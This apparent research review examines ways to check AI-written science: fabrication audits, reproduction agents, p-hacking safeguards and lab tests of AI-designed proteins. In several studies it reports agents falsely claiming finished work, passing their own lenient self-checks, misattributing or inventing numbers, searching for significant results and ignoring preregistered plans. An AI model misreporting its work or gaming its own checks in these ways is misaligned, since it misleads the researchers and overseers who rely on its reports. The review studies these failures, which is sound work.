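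To test FabScore, six AI researchers examined the fabrications it had reported in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody searched those papers for fabrications that FabScore had missed, so its recall is unknown. However, Chen and colleagues also ran the procedure with a different coding agent, which reported 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the researchers confirmed 270 of them. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, the first agent found at most about half of the real fabrications. The 21.2% figure also comes from the first agent, so it is probably too low for these papers.

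It may be too high for papers by current systems. Most of the 144 papers are from 2024 and 2025, and FARS, the newest source, had by far the lowest rate. But FARS also differs from the others in its design and the problems it works on, so newer models may not fully explain its low rate.

### Follow-up papers for working scientists

A test from October 2026 used much newer agents and harder research problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. They chose 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before it gives a wrong answer. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions.

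The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions they had to meet. They had internet access and no time limit. A submission then faced three gates:

1. **Integrity.** The paper matches the code and logs, and nothing in it is invented.
2. **Completeness.** All the required files and records are there.
3. **Sufficiency.** The work meets the standard that the scientist set in advance.

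Of the 135 submissions, only 21 passed the integrity gate, one of those was also complete, and none met the scientist's standard. The most common integrity problems were a mismatch between paper and code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68).

The 21 passes came from three of the newest models: GPT-6 Astra with 11, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. The other six agents had none. These counts make the gap between agents look wider than it was, because a submission had to pass every integrity question, and there were about 18 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of its questions, Opus 5.5 passed 90% and GPT-6 Astra passed 98%. If each answer were independent, an agent that passes 65% of questions would pass all 18 about once in 2,300 attempts, while one that passes 98% would do so about 70% of the time.

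The other two gates were just as strict. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked at least one required file or record, such as a plan dated before the experiment. If passing 90% of the questions had been enough, 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions would have met the scientist's standard. But 83 submissions missed scientific targets, which is more serious than a missing file.

Some agents falsely claimed to have completed their work because their own checks were faulty. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its program for launching experiments included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions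 and found such lenient self-checking in 58.

GPT-6 Astra, the model that came first, was also the grader. It graded each submission four times, and a pass on any question needed at least three of the four votes. Repetition reduces random error but doesn't remove any consistent bias in the model.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, also had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same questions. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both graders ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight ones last, so GPT-6 Astra's bias toward its own maker's models is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the figure of 21 out of 135 depends heavily on the choice of grader, and nobody has established which of the two grades more like a human expert.

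In the same study, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 18 submissions by hand and found no support for 53 of them. In 47 of those cases, the number appeared in the agent's files but described something else. One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the only match in the logs was a running time of 1.57 seconds. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. The other six of the 53 were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier paper.

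The written descriptions had similar faults. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when there had been nine. Results typed into the code appeared in only 2 of the 135 submissions, whereas fixed or simulated values made up about a third of what FabScore counted as fabrication. Newer agents may be more likely to run the experiment and then misreport it. But the two studies used different tasks and definitions, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* knew the integrity rules in advance.

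Misattribution makes it nearly useless to just search an agent's files for each number in its paper. That check would have accepted around nine in ten of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label of the matching entry in the results. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because the results contained 0.87487 under a label with the words "half chain entropy". It did not certify a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a setting.

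Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) were correctly attributed. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were correctly attributed too. A certificate is therefore good evidence of correct attribution, but a missing one is only a reason for a person to check. An AI model given the same evidence accepted far more of the correctly attributed numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

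Preventing these errors would be easier than finding them. If a program copies results from the files into the paper, nobody has to retype them, and each number stays linked to a particular run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to short calculations by requiring models to submit code and counting the code's output as their answer. Invented calculations were rare and occurred only in smaller models. But a research project with hundreds of runs gives an agent many more chances to pick the wrong result.

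### Human reviewers with access to the files

One large audit of this kind examined papers by FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma. FARS produced 166 papers about AI for about $1,120 each. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. The reviewers had the code, logs and raw outputs, and were told to look for eight kinds of integrity problem.

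The human reviewers reported a problem in 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 papers (27.9%). FabScore found fabrications in only 10% of the FARS papers it examined. A higher figure is expected from the reviewers because they also considered references, reasoning and experimental design, while FabScore checks only numbers and figure labels.

The papers had two reviews each on average, yet at most eight of the 39 drew a formal complaint from more than one reviewer. Either reviewers often missed what a colleague had seen, or they disagreed about what counts as an integrity problem. Some evidence points to disagreement. Of the 22 reviews that described an invented method or baseline, 20 made a formal complaint, compared with only 22 of the 64 that described a badly designed experiment, such as an unfair comparison or a suppressed result. An AI model sorted the reviews to produce these counts. The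 company also ran the study on its own system, although it published most of the reviews along with the papers.

### Rerunning published experiments

All these audits need the original code, which many researchers never release. An AI agent might be able to rebuild the experiment from the paper instead. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose one central result, an allowed error and a computing budget in advance. One target was 79.42% accuracy in classifying satellite images.

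Four agents attempted every paper once, and succeeded in 73 of 400 runs (18%). The best result depended on what the original researchers had released:

| Released with the paper | Agent's task | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

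An AI auditor graded the runs from their logs and outputs, and accepted the agents' claims of success only when the evidence supported them. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' verdicts, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.82.

The agents often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the paper. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. The four agents were also mostly small or inexpensive open-weight models, so the strongest agents of late 2026 might do much better. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly mastered an older benchmark that involves rerunning code known to work.

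For now, an agent's success at reproducing a result is much more informative than its failure. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers report a result that nobody could reproduce, and that an agent reproduces half of the other 80. It then succeeds on 40 papers, close to the best rate in the test, and all 40 results are reproducible. It fails on 60 papers, of which 20 have an irreproducible result, so a failure raises the probability that a result is irreproducible only from 20% to 33%.

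### Accurate reports of weak experiments

A paper can pass all of these checks and still be poor research. FabScore verified 97.9% of the claims it examined in FARS papers, a far higher share than for any other source. But human reviewers gave FARS papers an average of 3.17 out of 10, well below the acceptance threshold of 6. They criticised the experiments in 93% of the reviews, most often because a paper used too few datasets or its results might not hold in other settings. ScientistOne's papers did very well in its own audit, but an AI reviewer gave them an average of only 2.3 out of 4 for soundness.

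Comparing a paper with its code and logs shows whether they agree, but not whether the experiment was well designed. Suppose an agent trains its new method for twice as long as the method it compares it with, and says so in the paper. The logs contain the reported scores, the code does what the paper describes, and anyone can reproduce the result, but the new method may be no better than the old one. An auditor would find no discrepancy, because the mistake is in concluding that the method caused the improvement. The agent-written paper that Viet Nguyen reviewed for Kirgis and colleagues had the same kind of flaw, since its files were in order but its conclusion did not follow.

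## Claims drawn from existing data in economics and social science

Social scientists often cannot run experiments. For example, nobody can assign minimum wages to states at random, so economists study past increases using employment records and other existing data. An AI agent can do all of this observational research at a computer, from downloading the data to drafting the paper.

A reproduction of an economics or social science paper that uses existing data can succeed even if the code contains a mistake, if another reasonable choice of model would give a different answer, or if something other than the policy being studied caused the change.

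### Faulty code that reproduces

Even careful human research can contain coding errors that a reproducibility check misses. In a World Bank blog post, *AI is writing more research code*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) cite an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. The audit found that 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible, but 26 had substantive coding errors. Even if every irreproducible article was among those 26, at least 9 of the 26 had faulty code that still reproduced the published numbers. Because the audited articles were human work, these figures provide only a baseline for AI-produced research.

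The errors included duplicate observations, wrongly coded treatment variables (which record who was subject to a policy) and models that differed from those in the paper. Many of these mistakes trigger no error message. When two data files share an identifier that is not unique, one common command will still join them but may match the wrong records. In another of the post's examples, the code treats each person as independent, despite a comment describing an adjustment for similarities between people in the same village. Ignoring those similarities usually makes a result look more precise than it is.

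AI agents make silent errors too. Singh and colleagues mention a test in which agents gave correct results on econometric tasks 79% of the time, and 97% when they could run and revise their own code. In every remaining failure, the code ran but returned wrong numbers.

The World Bank team has turned its code-review checklists into instructions for an AI agent to run more than 60 checks. The agent found all three errors in a small test package, but the team had built the package to contain those errors. The agent reads only the code and documentation, so it can flag a risky command but can't tell whether the data contain duplicates.

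Another way to find coding errors is to have an agent write new analysis code from the raw data and a description of the method. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) did this for 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. With the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time. An *Economist* article quoted by Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, reports that the AI and human versions caused the discrepancies about equally often, and that the human share rose as the AI models improved. A mismatch is therefore a reason to inspect both versions.

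This kind of checking is now possible on a large scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on the published code and data of 4,452 articles from five top economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%). But a single mismatched number in an appendix can trigger a flag, so the figure is of little use for estimating how many articles reach a wrong conclusion.

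### Identifying assumptions and robustness checks

Correct code can still support a false claim about cause and effect. Suppose that one state raises its minimum wage and a neighbouring state does not, and that an economist compares the average number of workers per restaurant:

| State | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised its minimum wage | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| Did not | 23 | 21 | −2 |

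The first state gained one worker per restaurant while its neighbour lost two, so the economist estimates that the increase added three workers per restaurant. This estimate depends on an identifying assumption, which lets a researcher interpret a pattern in the data as a causal effect. Here, the assumption is that employment would have changed by the same amount in both states without the increase. That could be false if, for example, a large factory closed in the neighbouring state and restaurants there lost customers as a result. The first state might have gained one worker per restaurant even without the increase, in which case the true effect is zero.

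Nobody can observe what would have happened in the first state without its new law, so no program can confirm the assumption. Researchers can only look for signs that it is wrong. They might check whether employment in the two states moved together in earlier years, or whether the method also finds an effect on restaurants that already paid far more than the new minimum.

A robustness check repeats the analysis after changing a choice that a reasonable researcher could have made differently, such as how to count part-time workers or whether to include fast-food chains. If the estimate barely changes, it does not depend much on that choice. But robustness checks that share an assumption provide no evidence for it. For example, if every version uses the same neighbouring state as the comparison, a factory closure there could distort all of them.

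Schwartz and colleagues automated one robustness check, which removes a small amount of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This does not necessarily undermine an article's conclusion, because an article can report many estimates, and one close to zero can double after a tiny change. A reader has to judge from the argument whether the conclusion depends on the fragile estimate.

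### The Zurich project's test of AI verifiers

From January to April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of policies around the world. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so in *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI systems could check them.

The Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED) is a taxonomy of errors for which there is a ground truth. For example, a paper might state that it used certain data from the US Census Bureau, applied a certain regression method and found an effect of 15 percentage points. Each of these statements is either true or false, and a good verifier should report any that are false. The taxonomy is at version 0.92, and its creators do not claim that it is complete.

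The benchmark measures the share of errors from this taxonomy that a model finds. In the main test, each paper contains one planted error. In early 2025, the first "reasoning" models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July an OpenAI system, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

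The 99% figure may not apply to errors that arise naturally, partly because real papers often contain more than one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper has several errors, although they have not yet run that test on all of the newest models. Finding every error is also harder than finding any particular one. If a paper has five errors and a verifier has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it will find all five only about a third of the time.

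Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than an agent's own, because altering one part of a sound paper can make it contradict the rest. An agent that misunderstands a policy from the start may repeat the misunderstanding in its data, code and text, which then agree with one another. And because the benchmark contains only errors that fit the taxonomy, it can't measure how many other errors a verifier misses.

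A separate test measured precision by having an expert judge whether reported errors were real. That test used an earlier system, Codex 5.5, so its result does not show how many false alarms the system with 99% recall would raise. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to identify papers that did not need human review.

The project has since used an AI verifier on its 1,000 papers. According to the *Economist* article, every paper had errors and 842 had at least one severe error, some of which invalidated the main result. The finding that every paper had errors is weak evidence, because a verifier that looks for many kinds of error will usually report at least one. If it looks for 50 and wrongly reports each one in 3% of papers, it will report an error in 78% of flawless papers, assuming the false alarms are independent. The number of papers with severe errors is more worrying,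 though it also depends on how many of the verifier's reports are correct.

For comparison, *The Economist* worked with Refine, a research-verification company, to check 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models and a human reviewer found a grave error in about one in ten. The newspaper warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable, because the journals had already rejected most of what they received, and nobody had filtered the AI papers in the same way. Even so, the gap is large enough that a reader should expect an unreviewed AI-written policy paper from early 2026 to contain a serious mistake.

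### How a search produces false findings

A verifier that examines only the finished paper cannot tell how many other analyses the agent tried. This matters because of how researchers test for chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 5% or less. A single analysis of a nonexistent effect therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive, and *k* independent analyses have a 1 − 0.95*ᵏ* chance of at least one:

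| Independent analyses | Chance of at least one significant result | Expected number of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

Ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include teenagers or drop extreme values, produce 1,024 versions of a study. These versions use overlapping data, so they are not independent, and the chance of a false positive is lower than in the table but can still be far above 5%. A person might need months to try them all, while an agent can run thousands of analyses cheaply. If 1,000 independent analyses gave 50 significant results, about 25 would point in the same direction. The agent could present one as its main finding and several of the others as robustness checks.

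Selecting a result from existing data can mislead readers even when no one intends it to, as can picking the best of many benchmark scores. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that studies a minimum-wage increase, looks at both teenagers and adults, and reports on teenagers because the effect on them looks larger. Even if the agent carries out and describes its analysis perfectly, the p-value is misleading because the same data were used to choose the hypothesis and to test it.

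In another example, an agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value. This is a mild preference for stronger results, yet when the agent reports the first analysis, the false-positive rate is 9.75% instead of 5%, the same as if it had run two independent analyses and kept the one with the lower p-value.

Gunsilius and colleagues also gave four AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%. This request encourages agents to search for a significant result, so agents with narrower instructions might report false ones much less often.

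The instructions given to an AI can change its conclusions. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code judged a hypothesis to be supported in 2 of 20 runs under ordinary instructions. When researchers asked it to choose, from several defensible approaches, the result that best matched the hypothesis, the count rose to 18 of 20. A reader who saw only one of those 18 papers would not know about the request.

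### Logging every analysis

One remedy is to keep a record of everything the agent tried. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes how one company does this for tests that compare two versions of a product. Its employees wanted positive results, and in some sessions its AI agent suggested removing unfavourable days from the data. One employee asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across time periods or measures, and for exclusions made after seeing the results.

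A complete log also lets readers adjust the threshold for significance. If an agent ran 200 tests, a simple and strict correction is to divide 5% by 200 and accept only p-values of 0.025% or less. Some agents in the study by Gunsilius and colleagues tried to correct their own results for multiple tests, but the p-values were still invalid because the agents had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data. For example, an agent might plot employment for six age groups, see that only teenagers' employment changed, and run one test. The log would contain one test and six plots, and there is no standard way to count plots in the correction.

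When data are public, the log can also omit most of the analyses that have been tried. Someone can run fifty sessions and publish only the log of the best one, and other researchers may have explored the same data for years. Developers also release logs much less often than code. Ding and colleagues found code for 83% of the research systems they examined. The final code shows how the agent obtained the reported result but may not include the analyses it abandoned.

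### Registering a plan in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis and a method of analysis before collecting the data. A researcher who follows the plan cannot choose an analysis because it gives the best result. But *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that this protection depends on the data not existing yet. With public employment records, an agent can try 1,000 analyses one day and register the best one the next, and the time stamp on the plan won't show that the agent had already seen the results.

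An automated system can at least ensure that, within a single run, the plan comes before the results. In *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, the economist Furman describes Paperwright, a system that writes a paper from a one-line topic without further help. It writes and time-stamps its plan before it has any results. This prevents an agent from quietly revising the plan, but a user who dislikes the paper can start another run. The AI model may also have learned from published papers which analyses of a well-known dataset give significant results, so its plan may not be independent of the data even if the model has never opened the file.

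Agents may also ignore their plans. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Claude Code quoted a preregistered rule in its conclusion in 10 of 20 ordinary runs, but in only 2 of 20 when instructed to find support for the hypothesis. Someone therefore has to compare the paper with the plan.

Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol that restores the missing protection in studies that use language models to label data, for instance to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after some treatment. Such studies are increasingly common, and a researcher can often get the labels to show an effect by rewording the prompt. Under the protocol, the researcher registers the prompt and settings, then runs the study on the first suitable model released afterwards, so the prompt can't have been tuned to that model.

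They tested this on two tasks with no real effect, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next about 73% of the time. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven false findings disappeared. They counted an error of only 3 percentage points as a false finding, but a significance test in the food-diary task would have required 9, so the method may protect differently against larger errors. It also cannot help with the minimum-wage study, because employment records stay the same whichever model analyses them.

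### Using several analysts

Researchers can give the same data and question to several analysts to show how much the analysts' choices matter, instead of restricting those choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents running on four AI models. Each agent decided how to clean the data, which variables to include and what statistical method to use. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which summarises the study, the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams in similar projects. Changing the model or the persona in the prompt could shift the conclusions, even among analyses that an AI reviewer considered sound.

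This spread helps readers judge a single result. If one of 20 agents finds a significant effect and the other 19 find none, the positive result looks like chance. But someone who wants a positive answer can pick models and personas that tend to give one. The method works best when a person with no stake in the result chooses the models and personas and publishes every answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends many runs with models from at least two providers, since models from one company may behave similarly.

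Agreement between analysts is weaker evidence than it seems because they all use the same data. If restaurants in the sample happened to have a bad year, 20 agents could all find the same drop in employment. They may also all assume that the neighbouring state is a fair comparison.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that would be impractical with human researchers. An agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt, so one can measure how much its choice of analysis depended on the results. The procedure has four steps:

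1. Save the code for the analysis that the agent reported, along with its p-value.
2. Run this code on many random subsamples of the data, and separate those with a p-value at least as low as the reported one from the rest.
3. Give the agent its original instructions again on subsamples from both groups, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. Multiply the original p-value by the rate at which the agent chooses that analysis when the result is favourable, divided by its overall rate.

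Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 25% of the others. If there is no effect, favourable data should occur 3% of the time, so the agent would choose this analysis on 0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 25%, or about 26%, of all subsamples. Dividing 60% by 26% gives 2.3, and multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio gives a corrected p-value of about 0.07, which is no longer significant.

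In simulations, this method brought the rate of false positives close to 5%. The team also tried it on data from a well-known 1994 minimum-wage study. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. An agent's claim that it restrained its search is therefore poor evidence that it did so.

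The method requires the agent to describe its analysis accurately. It does not cover data in which observations depend on one another over time or space, unless researchers can group them into independent units. It also assumes that the user wrote the instructions without looking at the data. If a user tried ten prompts and kept the best, replaying the agent with that prompt would not reveal the other nine. With famous public datasets, a model that has memorized which analysis worked in published papers might choose it on every subsample, and the correction would not detect this.

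### Waiting for new data

Testing a claim on new data is the best protection against a result that an agent found by chance after trying many analyses. Holding back part of an existing dataset can serve the same purpose, but only if the agent has not already seen that part, which is hard to guarantee when the data are public. Splitting the dataset also leaves smaller samples, which make real effects harder to detect.

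In some fields, new public data arrive continually, so published results can be retested on them. Muravyev (2026), cited by Schwartz and colleagues, used AI to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles, then estimated 1,005 of them again on data from after the original study period. Findings about many policies can't be retested this way, because a particular law takes effect once and its consequences may take years to appear.

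Even a successful replication may repeat the original study's mistake about cause and effect. If states tend to raise their minimum wages when their economies are growing faster than their neighbours', the next increase will also seem to create jobs. Economists would learn more from a study that does not use neighbouring states, such as one that compares restaurants that had to raise pay with restaurants in the same state that already paid more.

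## Hypotheses and designs tested in the laboratory

Economists often have to wait for new data, but biologists, chemists and materials scientists can usually produce their own by making something and measuring it. If an AI system proposes a drug, a protein or a material, an experiment can show that the proposal doesn't work. But experiments are slow and expensive, while proposals cost very little. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that testing proteins in a laboratory still takes weeks. Researchers can therefore test only some of an AI system's proposals, and readers need to know how the researchers chose which to test, how many failed, and what the successful ones did.

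### From a prediction to a clinical trial

Much of the recent evidence concerns binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, usually another protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target, so designing a binder can be an early step towards a new drug. Researchers can test a binder in stages, each of which supports a stronger claim:

| Stage | Claim that a good result supports | What remains open |
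|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | A model expects the design to bind | Whether it binds at all |
| First laboratory test (assay) | It seems to bind under these conditions | Whether the result is an error or a quirk of the test |
| Independent repeat | The result does not depend on one batch or laboratory | Whether binding has any useful effect |
| Test in living cells, then in an animal | It has the intended effect in that system | Whether it is safe and effective in people |
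| Clinical trial | It has a measured benefit and measured side effects in the patients studied | Rare or delayed harms, and effects in other patients |

Materials scientists go through similar stages. They predict that a compound will be stable, make it, confirm its structure, check whether another laboratory can make it, and test it in a product such as a battery.

Computer predictions are weak evidence partly because a design tool often searches for proteins that a particular prediction model rates highly. A high rating from that model then shows only that the search worked. The website inventcures compared two design tools and found that each tool's designs scored well on its associated prediction model, so only a third model allowed a fair comparison. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* warns that computer-based tests of protein models are often of limited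 value, since better scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

Predictions are still useful for deciding what to test. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents designed binders for 16 targets without human input into any design decision. The agents ranked their designs with a combination of prediction models. In the laboratory, 27% of all the designs bound their targets, compared with 49% of those the agents ranked first. The ranking helped, but about half of the top-ranked designs still did not bind.

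### Checking the measurement

A dispute over new materials showed that laboratory measurements can also be wrong. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mixed and heated powders using recipes chosen by software. The team said the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. To identify each product, the A-Lab measured how the powder scattered X-rays, and software compared the pattern with those of the predicted crystals.

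A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One of their main objections was that the predictions gave each kind of metal atom its own positions in the crystal, while in many real compounds two metals share the same positions at random, which is called disorder. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can scatter X-rays very similarly. The critics argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, and that the automated analysis had not properly considered this possibility.

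The A-Lab's team accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do. Ding and colleagues think the dispute shows how much a claim of success depends on identifying the product reliably. Repeating the synthesis would not have settled the dispute, because the same software would have misidentified the new powder in the same way.

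In 2025 researchers from the same group released Dara, a program that gives several possible explanations of an X-ray pattern instead of one. This can alert people to an ambiguous result, but a program that relies on a list of known structures can still miss a structure that isn't on it.

Biologists use controls to check whether a test is working. A positive control, here a protein already known to bind the target, should give a positive result, and a negative control should give a negative one. In the Anthropic study, none of the designs for a target called MBP bound to it, but a known binder did, which shows that the target was working and the designs had failed. For another target, TrkA, one laboratory could not produce the known binders, so a negative result from that laboratory is harder to interpret.

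The study also used two independent laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience. Anthropic shuffled the designs and did not tell the laboratories which AI model had produced each one or how the model had ranked it. Adaptyv fixed the designs to a surface and washed the target over them, while Twist grew the designs in human cells and attached them to part of an antibody. A result that appears in both tests is unlikely to be a quirk of either. But the study counted 354 binders in total and Adaptyv identified 336, so at least 18 did not test positive at both laboratories.

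Both laboratories found that one target, mature GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to the equipment. Shanehsazzadeh excluded the 120 designs for this target, which is reasonable because the tests could not show whether they worked. Counting them as failures would lower the hit rate (the share of tested designs that bind) from 27% to 25%.

### OpenAI's protein designs

Anthropic's agents mostly ran existing protein-design programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes how OpenAI instead asked its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 to design the three-dimensional shapes itself, using reasoning and ordinary code. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, a specialised model still chose the amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) for each shape, and two others helped to decide which designs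 were worth testing.

OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 designs for five targets, and 35 (10.9%) bound. This is evidence that GPT-6.2 and the specialised models can produce binders together, but it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 contributed. To find out, researchers could put shapes from a much simpler method through the same specialised models and see how many of the resulting designs bind.

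OpenAI had higher hit rates when it redesigned existing proteins. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Redesign is easier because the original antibodies already bound the target. Combining the two experiments into one hit rate would greatly overstate how well the model designs binders from nothing.

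Faisal points out that OpenAI published no data on how tightly the designs bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic. The results therefore support only the claim that the designs bind. OpenAI plans to test whether the proteins do anything useful once attached.

### How many designs did they try?

An announcement that an AI system designed a successful binder means little without the number of designs tested. With a hit rate of 11%, 20 independent designs have a 90% chance (1 − 0.89²⁰) of producing at least one binder. If a laboratory reports only its success, readers cannot tell whether it tested 20 designs or succeeded on its first attempt.

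The 90% figure also assumes that every target is equally difficult. OpenAI's results varied widely between targets. The table shows what they would imply if Onava had tested the same number of designs for each target, about 64:

| Target | Designs that bound | Approximate hit rate | Chance of at least one binder in 20 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | Over 99% |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 93% |
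| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 80% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 61% |
| TrkA | 1 | 2% | 27% |

The last column averages 72%, so someone who picks one of these targets at random and tests 20 designs is considerably less likely to succeed than one would expect from the overall hit rate. The chance could be even lower for a new target.

The single success against TrkA also needs more confirmation than the 18 against IL-17A. Suppose the assay wrongly reports binding for 1% of designs that don't bind. If none of 64 designs for a target bind, there is a 47% chance that at least one will appear to. False positives at that rate could easily explain one success, but could not plausibly explain 18. Retesting that one design would cost much less than testing another 64.

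The designs tested in the laboratory may be a heavily filtered subset of those generated. Suppose an AI system generates 10,000 designs, of which 100 would bind. If researchers test 300 at random, they should find about three binders, a hit rate of 1%. If they instead use a good prediction model to choose 300 that include 60 of the binders, the hit rate is 20%, even though the same system generated the designs. Researchers should therefore report how many designs the system generated as well as how many they tested.

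### Comparing one method with another

Whether 11% is a good hit rate depends on what other methods would achieve on the same targets. 凤凰网 compares it with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives 10% to 15% as typical for the industry. GPT-6.2 is well behind by the first comparison and about average by the second. Neither comparison is reliable, because the targets, the tests and the definition of a binder may all have differed.

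A fair comparison would test both methods' designs for the same targets in the same laboratory. *Latent-X* (2025) compared a new design model with three existing ones in this way, under identical conditions. Such a comparison also needs enough designs. If two methods' true hit rates are 11% and 19%, researchers would have to test about 310 designs from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

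The Anthropic study compared its agents' designs for a target called RBX1 with people's designs from an earlier open competition. Of the agents' 90 designs, 28 (31%) bound RBX1, compared with 9 of 245 (3.7%) in the competition. This difference is much too large to be luck, but it could have several causes. The agents' reading material included reports and results from Adaptyv's competitions, so they may have learned from earlier attempts. They also had newer tools.

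Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, reports that Brandon Frenz, a biochemist who designs proteins, attributes the agents' success mainly to ESMFold2. Anthropic told the agents to use this prediction model, released a few months earlier, for scoring. If Frenz is right, human designers with the same tool might do just as well. But OpenAI also used ESMFold2 to filter designs and had a hit rate of only 11%, so ESMFold2 is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless OpenAI's targets were much harder. A direct test would be to give people and agents the same tools, targets and number of laboratory tests.

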